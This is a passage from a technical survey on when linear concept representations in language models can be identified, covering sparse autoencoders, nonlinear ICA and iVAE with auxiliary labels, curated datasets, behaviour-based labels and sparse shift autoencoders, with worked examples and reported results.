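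The method resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with two changes that follow from the theory. First, the encoder is linear apart from a normalisation step, without the usual function that sets negative entries to zero. Second, the entries stand for log probabilities, so the sparsity penalty should apply to their exponentials. An entry of zero in an ordinary SAE means that a feature is absent, but a log probability of zero means that the concept is certainly present. In practice, an exact exponential makes training unstable, so the method uses smoother functions that behave similarly for negative inputs.

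Liu, Gao and colleagues trained twelve variants on 200 million tokens of text. They compared the most promising with three kinds of SAE on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, measuring how well the learned features correlated with estimates from supervised probes for the same 27 concepts. The best variant reached correlations of about 0.70–0.80, compared with 0.60–0.70 for the SAEs, but one of the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately.

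The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it was designed to recover the log probabilities that the probes estimate, and SAEs were not. Practical tasks give a more neutral test. Classifiers trained on 4 to 128 labelled examples from each of 113 datasets often did better with the new features than with SAE features, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, the new features did better in nearly every case.

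### More concepts than dimensions

Concept Component Analysis needs its sparsity penalty partly because a language model may represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. An activation typically has a few thousand coordinates, while Joshi and colleagues mention potentially billions of concepts. In that case the matrix A has many more columns than rows, and different lists of concepts can produce the same activation.

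When three concepts share two dimensions, texts that express different concepts can have the same activation. Let the columns of A be (1,0) for colour, (1,1) for tone and (0,1) for shape, and code pink, warm and round as 1 and grey, cold and square as 0. A warm description of a square grey frame has the activation (1,1). A cold description of a round pink frame has the activation (1,0) + (0,1), which is also (1,1). The two texts differ in all three concepts, but no probe of z, linear or otherwise, can tell them apart, even if A is known exactly.

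Identifiability proofs that undo A need different concept values to give different activations, so they cannot apply to the full list of concepts. The usual escape is to recover only a subset, such as the chosen concepts of Rajendran and co-authors or the varying concepts of Joshi and colleagues. For a pair of texts, the difference in activations is

$$\tilde z - z = A\delta = A_V\,\delta_V,$$

where V is the set of varying concepts and $A_V$ contains only their columns. Everything that stays the same within each pair cancels. If colour and tone vary in the example and shape does not, $A_V$ has the columns (1,0) and (1,1) and is invertible, although A is not. In general V can have at most as many members as z has dimensions, and the columns in $A_V$ must be linearly independent. This is enough to recover the changes up to an invertible matrix, provided they span every direction, and separating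 the concepts takes further assumptions about which ones change together.

Taking differences also allows a weaker linearity hypothesis. Suppose that $z = A_V c_V + r$, where $r$ is any function of the concepts outside $V$, however nonlinear. Since $r$ is the same for both texts, it cancels too. The concepts in $V$ must still contribute linearly, and their contribution must not depend on the other concepts.

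The other option is to assume that only a few concepts are active in any one text. Many concepts can then share a small space, because the assumption rules out most combinations that would produce the same activation. Whether this determines the concepts uniquely depends on how few are active at once and how their directions overlap.

### Circles and cylinders

Some features do not lie along a line at all. Lee and colleagues cite work by Engels and co-authors, who found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year on circles. If the days are numbered k = 0 to 6, the relevant part of the activation is roughly

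$$a_1\cos(2\pi k/7) + a_2\sin(2\pi k/7).$$

This circular representation is not linear in k. The last day of the week is next to the first on the circle, although they are numbered 6 and 0. No single vector advances every day by one, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Friday to Saturday.

However, a circle lies in a plane, so the activation is linear in the cosine and sine of the angle. We can keep z = Ac by giving the day of the week two entries in c. The log-posterior account is even more flexible, since it gives a seven-valued concept up to seven columns and does not require them to lie on a line.

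That preserves the equation but weakens the guarantees somewhat. The cosine and sine cannot vary independently, since their squares always add to one, and a rotated pair of axes would describe the circle equally well. The natural goal is therefore blockwise recovery of the plane, because there is no single direction per concept here for a method to recover. The counterexamples refute the strong hypothesis if it requires each feature to be a single direction.

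In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that concepts have fixed directions, but reject the assumption, common in work on steering, that a suitable choice of inner product can make unrelated concepts perpendicular. This is impossible when there are more concepts than dimensions, so steering one concept will disturb others.

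In their picture, an axis runs from a text's current representation to one that expresses the target concept, and a plane lies at right angles to it. A steering vector usually has a component in the plane, and whether that component helps or hinders depends on the text's mixture of concepts. Different mixtures can produce the same axis, so one cannot tell from the axis which directions in the plane will help.

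The experiments covered 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, with steering applied about one third and two thirds of the way through each network. In Gemma, shrinking the perpendicular component of the steering vector made the target concept appear later but kept the output coherent for longer. Texts with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034), though they should if the axis determined a text's response to steering.

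The finding is a useful warning about steering, but it is weak evidence for a cylinder. Any vector can be split into parts along and perpendicular to an axis, so the decomposition itself is not evidence, and nonlinear processing in later layers could also make similar texts respond differently to steering. Whether the cylinder is correct has little effect on the identifiability theorems, which require the columns for the concepts of interest to be linearly independent, a much weaker condition than being perpendicular.

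### The theory covers the last layer

A more serious gap is that the arguments of Roeder and colleagues, Marconato and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Liu, Gong and colleagues all use the inner product f(x)·g(y), which involves only the activation just before the output. A middle layer is followed by further nonlinear layers. If those layers are flexible enough, another model could apply any invertible nonlinear map to its middle activations and undo it in the next layer without changing its predictions. Two models with equal predictions therefore need not have middle layers that agree up to a matrix.

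Yet linear methods tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues describe a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which probing and steering were most effective at layer 15 of 28. The middle layers also did best in experiments on sentiment and political perspective. But the nonlinear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer, where the theory predicts linearity. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

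Joshi and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by analysing activations from after the last layer. A researcher who studies another layer can still assume z = Ac and apply the same identifiability theorems, since they do not depend on why the activations are linear in the concepts. But the evidence for that assumption then has to come from experiments with particular concepts at that layer, because the results about next-token prediction do not support it there.

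## Auxiliary labels: datasets and behaviours that mark a concept

Even when z = Ac holds exactly, activations alone determine the concepts only up to an unknown invertible matrix. One remedy is to record a label for each text, such as which shop published a product description. The label helps if it changes how often concept values occur but not how they produce a text and its activation. Any alternative explanation must then reproduce the activations under every label with the same mixing function, and many that work for one label fail for another.

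The Gaussian concepts that defeated factor analysis give a simple example. Suppose that in one shop's descriptions colour and tone are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and consider the rotated concepts

$$c'_1 = \frac{c_1+c_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad c'_2 = \frac{c_1-c_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The covariance of the rotated concepts is half the difference between the variances of colour and tone. Here that is zero, so the rotated concepts are independent too, and an analyst cannot rule them out. In a second shop, colour has variance 4 and tone still has variance 1, so the covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. An analyst who assumes that the concepts are independent within each shop can now rule out the rotation.

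Not every label helps in this way. If the second shop sells pinker products, so that mean colour rises from 0 to 2 and both variances stay at 1, the rotated concepts have different means but are still independent. The label is informative about colour but doesn't rule out the rotation.

### Why 2n + 1 labels can be enough

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved that labels can separate concepts even when the mixing function is an arbitrary smooth, invertible map. ICA is short for independent component analysis. They assume that the n concepts are independent once the label u is known:

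$$\log p(c\mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^n q_i(c_i,u).$$

The concepts may still be correlated across the whole dataset, for instance if one shop sells mostly pink products and describes them in warm language, while another sells mostly grey products and describes them in cold language.

The main step of the proof is counting equations. Let c′ be a rival's concept values, and let v map them to the true values, c = v(c′).

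1. The rival's log density under label u equals the true log density at v(c′) plus a term for how much v stretches space. That term is the same for every label, so subtracting the equation for a reference label u₀ removes it. With $D_i(c_i,u) = q_i(c_i,u) - q_i(c_i,u_0)$, and D′ for the rival's version, this leaves $\sum_i D'_i(c'_i,u) = \sum_i D_i(v_i(c'),u)$.
2. Differentiate with respect to two different rival concepts, c′ⱼ and c′ₖ. Each term on the left depends on only one rival concept, so the left side vanishes:

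$$0 = \sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{\partial^2 D_i}{\partial c_i^2}\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial c'_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial c'_k} + \frac{\partial D_i}{\partial c_i}\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial c'_j\,\partial c'_k}\right].$$

3. At any given point, this is a linear equation in 2n unknowns, which are the n products of first derivatives of v and the n second derivatives. The unknowns do not depend on the label, but their coefficients do, so each label other than u₀ supplies another equation.
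4. If 2n labels supply linearly independent equations, all the unknowns are zero. Each true concept then depends on only one of the rival's concepts.

With the reference label, this makes 2n + 1 labels, or five for colour and tone. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the requirement that the equations be independent the assumption of variability, and regard it as the only assumption in their theorem that isn't weak or natural. The labels must affect the concepts in sufficiently different ways, so even a hundred shops would not meet the requirement if they all sold nearly the same mix of products.

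The proof also suggests a training method, in which a network learns to distinguish real pairs of data and label from pairs with shuffled labels. The network's output must be a sum of terms that each involve one hidden unit and the label. Given unlimited data, a flexible enough network and an invertible map from data to hidden units, each unit becomes an invertible function of one concept.

The independence assumption excludes some tempting labels. If a label u is computed from the text and equals c₁ + c₂, then once u is known, c₁ = u − c₂, so each concept determines the other. A score for how "appealing" a description sounds, calculated from its wording, could make colour and tone dependent in this way. A useful label therefore has to carry information that is not already in the text.

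### What the label has to change

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, combined this idea with the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data from hidden variables and to infer those variables from data. Their version, iVAE (the "i" stands for identifiable), gives the hidden variables a distribution that depends on the label:

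$$p(c_i\mid u) = \frac{Q_i(c_i)}{Z_i(u)}\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(c_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

The functions T determine which features of a concept's distribution the label can change, and λ(u) sets how much they change. For a Gaussian concept whose mean and variance both change, k = 2 and the functions are c and c². Z keeps the total probability at one, and Q is a factor that does not depend on the label.

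The first theorem needs nk + 1 labels whose λ vectors differ in nk independent directions. It recovers the values of the functions T up to an invertible matrix and a shift, so concepts may still be mixed. Whether the matrix reduces to a reordering depends on k:

- If k is at least 2, mild smoothness conditions are enough, and each concept is recovered up to a function of its own. With k = 2 this again takes 2n + 1 labels.
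- If k = 1, n + 1 labels are enough, provided that T is not monotonic. A label that changes only the variance qualifies, because c² falls and then rises.
- If the concepts are Gaussian and only their means change, the matrix cannot be reduced to a reordering. The pinker shop is a case of this.

The exception matters for steering because a difference-of-means vector uses only the shift in the average. That shift cannot separate Gaussian concepts unless the analyst also knows something else, such as that the label shifts only one of them.

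Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on simulated data with five hidden variables, 40 labels and 1,000 samples per label. It reached an MCC above 0.95, while three variational autoencoders that ignored the labels failed to recover the variables. In another simulation, where one observed variable was enough to predict the label, an earlier method that learns by classifying labels reached high accuracy without separating the concepts. iVAE, which models the whole distribution of the data, did not have this problem. Predicting a label accurately is therefore weak evidence that a network has isolated the concepts behind it.

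The original paper also claimed the theorem covers discrete data. The team later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, though their experiments suggest recovery may be possible. This matters for language models because they compute their activations from discrete text. The activations are vectors of real numbers, but assuming they have a smooth density is therefore an idealisation.

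### Selecting datasets for a few concepts

The larger obstacle is the number of labels. Both theorems try to recover every concept, and nobody knows how many concepts lie behind ordinary text. Rajendran and colleagues ask only for the n concepts that interest the analyst. They assume that each text corresponds to a vector in a latent space, through a map that may be highly nonlinear but never sends two vectors to the same text. We can write z for this vector, because activations take its place in their experiment on a language model. A concept is a linear function of the vector,

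$$c_i = r_i\cdot z,$$

where the vectors r₁, …, rₙ are linearly independent. These vectors serve to detect concepts, and generally differ from the columns of A, which serve to steer them.

The data consist of one base dataset and several selected ones. To build a dataset of warm descriptions, for example, a curator goes through the base dataset and keeps those whose tone appears to have the chosen value. The curator's reading of the tone is noisy. If dataset e selects for the concepts in the set $S_e$, with target values $b_{ei}$ and Gaussian noise of variance σ², its density is

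$$p_e(z) \propto p(z)\prod_{i\in S_e}\exp\left[-\frac{(c_i-b_{ei})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

Dividing the base density by this one cancels p(z). Up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$G_e = \sum_{i\in S_e}\frac{(c_i-b_{ei})^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The stretching term for a nonlinear map also cancels, so an analyst can estimate $G_e$ from the texts without knowing z. Because p(z) no longer appears, the concepts may be correlated in any way in the base dataset. This is an advantage over the theorems of Hyvärinen and colleagues and of Khemakhem and colleagues, which require the concepts to be independent given the label.

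Two assumptions ensure that the datasets are diverse enough. Let $M$ be the matrix with one row per selected dataset and one column per concept, where an entry is $1/\sigma^2$ if that row's dataset selects for that column's concept and 0 otherwise. Let $B$ be the matrix of the same shape with $b_{ei}/\sigma^2$ wherever $M$ has $1/\sigma^2$, and 0 elsewhere.

- **First assumption:** M has rank n, and there is a vector v such that $v^\top M = 0$ while $v^\top B$ has no zero entry.
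- **Second assumption:** for every two concepts i and j, some dataset selects for i but not for j, and some dataset selects for j but not for i.

The first assumption requires at least n + 1 selected datasets, because n linearly independent rows would leave no suitable v. Including the base dataset, the total is n + 2. This is usually also enough, because the first assumption holds with probability one if any n rows of M are linearly independent and the target values come from a continuous distribution.

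### Checking the conditions for colour and tone

Take n = 2 and σ² = 1, and select the first dataset for colour, the second for tone and the third for both. Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}b_{11}&0\\0&b_{22}\\b_{31}&b_{32}\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

M has rank 2 and $v^\top M = (0,0)$. The other product is $v^\top B = (b_{11}-b_{31},\ b_{22}-b_{32})$, so the third dataset's target value must differ from the first's for colour and from the second's for tone. The second assumption holds because the first dataset selects for colour alone and the second for tone alone.

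A natural design would fail this test. Its three datasets would contain pink descriptions, warm descriptions and descriptions that are both. With pink and warm coded as 1, all the target values are 1, and $v^\top B = (0,0)$. If the third dataset instead contains grey, cold descriptions, with target values of 0, then $v^\top B = (1,1)$ and the condition holds.

The log ratios make the reason visible. In the successful design they are

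$$G_1=\tfrac12(c_1-1)^2,\qquad G_2=\tfrac12(c_2-1)^2,\qquad G_3=\tfrac12(c_1^2+c_2^2).$$

The analyst can learn from G₁ and G₂ how far each concept is from 1 in a given text, but not whether it is above or below 1. The squares cancel in G₁ + G₂ − G₃, leaving 1 − c₁ − c₂, so the analyst also learns the sum of the concepts. That sum determines which side of 1 each concept is on, except in coincidental cases, such as when the two distances are equal. In the failed design, G₃ equals G₁ + G₂, so the third dataset adds no information. The theorem gives no guarantee for this design, though Rajendran and colleagues suspect that n + 1 datasets might be enough under other assumptions.

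The analyst does not need to know which concepts each dataset selects for. The texts that minimise $G_e$ form a surface, and each selected concept reduces its dimension by one. A nonlinear map bends the surface but preserves its dimension. The proof therefore uses the dimensions of such surfaces, for sums of log ratios over different groups of datasets, to count the concepts each group involves. These counts determine M up to the order of its columns. The proof then recovers the target values, up to the sign and origin of each concept, and finally the concepts themselves.

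### What seven datasets buy

Suppose the latent space has 1,000 dimensions and the analyst wants five concepts.

| Approach | Datasets in general | Datasets in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the chosen concepts with the two diversity assumptions | n + 2 | 7 |
| Recover the chosen concepts by adapting the iVAE proof | 2n + 1 | 11 |
| Recover the whole latent space | at least about its dimension | about 1,000 |

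The adapted iVAE proof requires the combined matrix (M, B) to have rank 2n and the analyst to know the number of concepts, but it allows the selection noise to vary between datasets. The other theorem otherwise requires less, but it needs the noise for each concept to be the same in every dataset that selects for that concept. This may be hard to arrange if different people curate the datasets.

The requirements are weaker because only the chosen concepts are identified. The analyst gets the value of each of the five on every text, up to order, scale and shift. That is enough for detection but may not be enough for steering. An engineer can choose a vector that changes the first concept and leaves the other four unchanged, but the theorem does not limit the vector's effect on concepts outside the five.

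The meaning of a recovered concept also depends on the curator, because the vector r is defined as whatever the selection responds to. If a curator looking for warm descriptions slightly favours pink ones, every dataset that selects for "tone" may select for the same blend of warm and pink, and the concept recovered under the theorem will be that blend. Selecting texts is much easier than intervening on the process that writes them, but it does not prevent this mistake or reveal the causal arrows between concepts.

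### Synthetic data and truthfulness

Rajendran and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic data, with n + 1 selected datasets and a base dataset drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. They trained a network to distinguish each selected dataset from the base one, giving its last layer the quadratic form of the log ratios. They tried two concepts in three dimensions, three in four, and four in eight, each with linear and nonlinear mixing. The MCC ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

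The lower scores suggest that some mixing remained. For three concepts with linear mixing, the learned values explained 99% of the variance in the true ones, but the MCC was 0.86, so the network had apparently learned the right subspace without fully separating the concepts in it.

In their second experiment, Rajendran and colleagues tried to make Meta's LLaMA-7B more truthful. They used the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They started from inference-time intervention, Li and co-authors' method of adding a steering vector to activations while the model answers. One version of the vector is the average difference between the activations of true and false answers to the same questions. Rajendran and colleagues argue that if the pairs are diverse, irrelevant differences average out and the truthful direction remains.

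They then let the vector depend on the input. Write dᵢ for the difference in activations for the i-th pair, s(x) for a sentence embedding (a vector that summarises the meaning of a text), and sᵢ for the embedding of the false answer. The steering vector is

$$\eta(x)=\sum_i \big(s(x)\cdot s_i\big)\,d_i = W s(x),\qquad W=\sum_i d_i s_i^\top.$$

Pairs that resemble the current input thus count for more. W is the steering matrix, which has to be computed only once.

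| Intervention | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 2.16 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 2.19 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 27.0% | 2.21 |
| Average difference | 28.8% | 2.41 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 2.61 |

The steering matrix was the most accurate method, but it beat the average difference by only 0.7 percentage points and disturbed the model more. Cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts text, rose from 2.16 to 2.61. Rajendran and colleagues compared the methods at different steering strengths, so it is unclear whether the matrix would still have been the most accurate at an equal loss. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

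The experiment does not test the theorem. It assumes that large-scale training has already undone the nonlinear map, leaving at most a linear transformation, and that truth is a linear concept in the resulting activations. It used labelled pairs for a single concept rather than n + 2 diverse datasets, and it did not compare a recovered concept with a known one. A vector that blended truthfulness with caution might raise the score just as well, so a higher score would not show that the method had separated the two.

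If truth were a single direction and everything else averaged out, any reasonable weighting of the pairs should give about the same vector, as Rajendran and colleagues point out. An advantage for weights that change with the question would then be slightly surprising, so the result, if anything, counts slightly against that assumption. But the gap is too small to conclude much either way.

### The model's own behaviour as a label

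Curated datasets require someone to decide in advance which concepts matter. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's behaviour as the label. In the main example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and no for painters, and for occupations in between it answers yes more often for men. Grouping the biographies by the probability of "yes" gives four behaviour classes, and the aim is to recover the two concepts behind them, occupation and gender.

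A behaviour class is computed from the text, so it is the kind of label that Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against. Among biographies in one class, occupation and gender may well depend on each other. Goyal and colleagues therefore make two assumptions about how concepts produce the class, and none about how concepts are distributed within it.

The first is that the class is logit-linear in the d concepts. For class k with weight vector $w_k$,

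$$p(k\mid c)=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot c)}{\sum_j\exp(w_j\cdot c)}.$$

Suppose a network compresses the activation into d numbers, ĉ, and a linear classifier on ĉ matches these class probabilities exactly. By their first theorem, ĉ then equals the true concepts up to an invertible matrix and a shift. The proof is close to that of Roeder and colleagues, with behaviour classes in place of tokens. It requires more classes than concepts, and the differences between the weight vectors must span all d dimensions.

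The second assumption removes the matrix. It requires every concept to be the differentiating one for at least one pair of classes. A concept is the differentiating one for classes k and l if, for some text from k and some text from l, replacing the concept's value in the first text with its value in the second changes the first text's class to l. Replacing any other single concept in this way must never change the class from k to l. In the salary example, gender separates the two middle classes and occupation separates the highest from the lowest.

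Some text in class k and some text in class l therefore differ in exactly one concept, so the classes provide the sparse change that other theorems get from paired texts. During training, the network estimates one coordinate and a shift for each pair of classes, then searches sampled texts for two whose codes differ by about that shift. Together, the estimated shifts must cover all d coordinates. The second theorem states that if both assumptions hold, a network that meets these requirements recovers each concept up to order and scale.

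### A behaviour that needs two changes

A hypothetical example illustrates how demanding the one-concept assumption is. A model responds to requests according to two concepts, whether the topic is dangerous and whether the user wants detailed instructions, each coded as 0 or 1. It answers plainly if both are 0, adds a warning if exactly one is 1, and refuses if both are 1.

Going from a plain answer to a refusal requires changing two concepts, so no single concept differentiates those classes. Going from a plain answer to a warning, or from a warning to a refusal, requires changing only one, but it can be either concept, so neither is the differentiating one. No pair of classes therefore satisfies the definition, and the second theorem does not apply.

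The first theorem also fails. The requests (0, 1) and (1, 0) lead to the same behaviour, so every difference between weight vectors must give the two concepts equal weight. The classes contain information only about the sum c₁ + c₂, so more data on this behaviour cannot separate danger from detail.

Finer labels would solve the problem. Suppose the model warns the user when the topic is dangerous, asks about the user's purpose when the request is detailed, refuses when both are true, and otherwise gives a plain answer. Plain answers and warnings then differ only in danger, while plain answers and questions about purpose differ only in detail. The assumption holds even though refusals differ from plain answers in both. It depends on whether the intermediate combinations produce their own behaviours and whether the analyst's classes are fine enough to distinguish them.

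### Biographies and refusals

Goyal and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic data built to satisfy the one-concept assumption. With two concepts and linear mixing, it reached an MCC of 0.99, against 0.76 for an autoencoder and 0.60 for an autoencoder that also predicted the class. With nonlinear mixing or three concepts, the method scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Its lead was sometimes small, as in the hardest setting, with three concepts and dense nonlinear mixing, where the better baseline reached 0.86.

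Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 real biographies and the activations of three language models, but they simulated the behaviour by assigning the four classes from gender and occupation labels. The assumption about classes therefore held by construction again. The method's MCC was 0.85 on DistilBERT, 0.79 on Qwen-7B and 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.32, 0.69 and 0.54 for autoencoding with prediction.

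Goyal and colleagues also compared their method with published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. On a measure of whether each learned feature captures at most one concept, their method scored 0.86. The best SAE scored 0.76, even when the true labels were used to pick its most predictive feature for each concept. They acknowledge, however, that SAEs are not trained to predict this behaviour. Their method also benefited from concept labels, which the theorem does not require. They chose the size and depth of their network by its disentanglement score on validation data, which can only be calculated with the true concepts.

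Goyal and colleagues studied refusals by Llama-3.1-8B as a case without known concepts. They used 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless prompts and 500 that sound harmful but are not. They grouped the prompts by whether the probability of refusal was high, medium or low, and trained a two-dimensional code. Moving from one kind of prompt to another changed both coordinates when they trained the code without the one-concept constraint. Adding the constraint aligned the groups with the axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic.

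They take this as a sign that the assumption suits naturally occurring data. That seems too generous, because the training penalises codes in which classes do not differ along single coordinates, so we should expect some alignment with the axes even if the assumption is false. Three classes are also the minimum for two concepts. If the probability of refusal depends on a single blend of harmfulness and topic, its three levels can identify only that blend, as in the example of danger and detail. With separate labels for harmfulness and topic, we could check whether this happens.

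### Labels that nobody has observed

These results share a pattern that Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, turn into a general framework. An attribute a, such as a shop or a selection rule, sets the parameters of a distribution over concepts, and the concepts then produce the data through a mixing function that is the same for every attribute. The central quantity is the attribute potential,

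$$\Delta_a(c)=\log p(c\mid a)-\log p(c\mid a_0),$$

where a₀ is a reference attribute. In the setting of Rajendran and colleagues, it is −G plus a constant. For concepts that are independent given the label, it is a sum with one term per concept.

The framework extends the two checks of Squires and Ravikumar to data with labels. If two explanations agree on the data for every observed attribute, some transformation τ links their concepts, and their potentials must satisfy $\Delta'_a(c)=\Delta_a(\tau(c))$. To prove identifiability, one must then show that only harmless transformations satisfy these equations. This last step needs a separate argument for each class of models, and Yi and colleagues take theirs from the earlier papers when they recover the nonlinear ICA and iVAE results.

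When the labels are not diverse enough, the concepts can be only partly identified. Suppose that each attribute a multiplies a common density over the concepts c by exp(f(a)·c), for some unknown vector f(a). If the differences f(a) − f(a₀) from a reference attribute a₀ span the whole concept space, the concepts are determined up to an invertible matrix and a shift. If they span only part of it, the same guarantee holds for the projection of the concepts onto that part, and the rest can be arbitrary. For example, let the attribute be the shop, and let c₁ and c₂ be colour and tone. If every shop that favours pink also favours warm language to the same degree, all the differences are multiples of (1, 1), and the analyst can recover only the sum c₁ + c₂, not colour and tone separately.

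The other addition concerns combinations of attributes that are missing from the data. Suppose an analyst has a base dataset, one selected for pink and one selected for warm, but none selected for both. If the potential for the missing combination is the sum of the potentials for pink and warm, any two explanations that agree on the three datasets must also agree on the fourth. The result extends to interactions between criteria. Ten selection criteria give 1,024 possible combinations, but if the potentials involve interactions between at most two criteria, explanations that agree on the 56 combinations of two or fewer criteria must agree on all 1,024.

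Those 56 datasets cannot show whether three criteria interact, so the limit on interactions has to come from outside the data. The guarantee also does not require the concepts to be separated. Two explanations can make the same predictions for every combination of criteria but differ in which concepts lie behind them.

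## Paired texts in which few concepts change

Researchers can use labels to compare collections of texts, but they can also compare two individual texts that differ in only some respects. If activations are linear in concepts, everything that stays the same within a pair cancels from the difference in activations, as discussed under linearity. The difference is then $A_V\,\delta_V$, the contribution of the varying concepts V, so only those have to be recovered.

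Subtraction does not separate the remaining concepts, because an invertible matrix L can still mix them. Every description has some colour and some tone, but when two descriptions differ only in colour, the entry of δ for tone is exactly zero. Mixing the concepts tends to make such entries nonzero, so an analyst can look for the explanation with the most zeros.

### Earlier results on sparse changes

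Locatello, Poole and colleagues first worked out the idea for images in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). They considered pairs of images that share some factors, such as two frames from a video of a robot arm. Their theorem allows any smooth, invertible mixing function and guarantees recovery of the factors up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each one. The analyst does not need to know which factors changed, but must know how many, and that number must be the same in every pair. The factors must also be independent and continuous. For each factor, there must be a nonzero chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly drawn pairs.

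When the number of changes is unknown, Locatello and colleagues use a rule of thumb that treats a coordinate as unchanged if it moves by less than the midpoint between the smallest and largest movements in that pair. They note that this always gives the right number of changes if the network has already separated the factors, but this is rather circular because separating the factors is the goal of training.

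Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, dropped the independence assumption and asked for more control over the changes instead. In their setting, the same set of unknown shifts δ₁, …, δₘ acts on every sample. The analyst looks for an encoder whose output moves by a fixed amount δ′ₖ under each shift. If a is the map from true concepts to learned ones, then

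$$a(c+\delta_k) = a(c)+\delta'_k$$

for every c. Under some smoothness conditions, if the shifts span the whole concept space, only a linear map plus a constant can satisfy this. The shifts therefore reduce a nonlinear problem to a linear one. If each shift changes a single concept, and the analyst admits only guesses δ′ₖ with a single non-zero entry, what remains is order, scale and a constant offset.

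Shifts that change blocks of concepts give blockwise recovery if the analyst knows which shifts act on the same block. Overlapping blocks can allow finer recovery. Suppose the concepts are the horizontal and vertical positions of two balls. Some shifts change both coordinates of one ball, and others change both horizontal positions or both vertical positions. Each coordinate is then the only one in both its ball's block and its direction's block, so all four can be separated.

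In simulations with 20 concepts, Ahuja and colleagues reached an MCC of 0.99 when every sample underwent every one-concept shift, and between 0.82 and 0.88 when each sample underwent only one. Text is probably closer to the second case, because few documents come with a full set of edited versions.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) allows the variables to influence one another. Each pair shows a system before and after an intervention on at most one variable, which is not identified, while the noise behind all the others stays fixed. The interventions must cut the target off from its usual causes, and every variable must be the target in some pairs. The theorem shows that the pairs then determine both the variables and the causal graph, up to relabelling and an invertible function of each variable.

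Changing one concept can also change others that depend on it. In the shop whose copywriters write more warmly about pink products, tone equals 0.8 times colour plus other influences. Changing a frame from grey to pink raises colour by 1 and tone by 0.8, so a single intervention gives δ two non-zero entries. Sparsity in the theorem for language models depends on the number of changed concepts, not the number of interventions, so pairs like this are less sparse than they look.

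The algebra behind that theorem comes from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022), which studied many prediction tasks instead of pairs. The tasks share one representation, and each depends on only a few of its entries. If the representation mixed the factors, the tasks would need more entries, so an analyst can rule out mixing by requiring the predictors to be sparse. The factors may be correlated in any way. On images of simple 3D scenes, the method still separated strongly correlated factors, while a method based on independent component analysis did much worse.

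In *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied sparsity to unpaired data in which each observation carries information about only some of the hidden variables. They proved one result for linear mixing, with no parametric assumptions about the causal model, and another for piecewise linear mixing, which requires the variables to be Gaussian.

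### The sparse shift theorem

Joshi and colleagues carry the argument over to language models by putting concept shifts in the place of task weights. Their sparse shift autoencoder has an encoder r, which turns a difference of activations into a code with one entry per varying concept, and a decoder q, which rebuilds the difference. Both are linear apart from constant terms. The training problem is

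$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (\tilde z-z) - q(r(\tilde z-z))\big\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\tilde z-z)\rVert_0 \le \beta,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries of a vector. The theorem rests on five conditions:

1. Activations are linear in concepts, z = Ac.
2. The map $A_V$ is injective, which means that the columns of A for the varying concepts are linearly independent.
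3. The concept shifts in the data span all |V| dimensions.
4. The supports vary enough. For every varying concept j, the pairs that leave j fixed must between them change all the other varying concepts.
5. Shift sizes are continuous. Among pairs that change the same set of concepts, the sizes of the changes have a joint density, so they satisfy any particular linear equation with probability zero.

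Nothing in the list requires the concepts to be independent, and nobody has to say which concepts changed in which pair.

The first three conditions are enough for linear identifiability, without any bound on the code. The proof, leaving the constant terms aside, is short:

1. If the decoder is $A_V$ and the encoder is its left inverse, the reconstruction is perfect. The lowest possible error is therefore zero, and every optimal solution must reach it.
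2. Let R and Q be the matrices of any optimal encoder and decoder. Then $A_V\delta_V = QRA_V\delta_V$ for every shift in the data.
3. The shifts span the whole space, so $A_V = QRA_V$.
4. Since $A_V$ is injective, the square matrix $RA_V$ must be invertible. Call its inverse L. Then $Q = A_V L$, and the code for a shift is $L^{-1}\delta_V$.

The third step would fail if every description that became pinker also became warmer by the same amount, because the differences would then determine only the sum of the colour and tone columns.

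### How counting zeros removes the mixing

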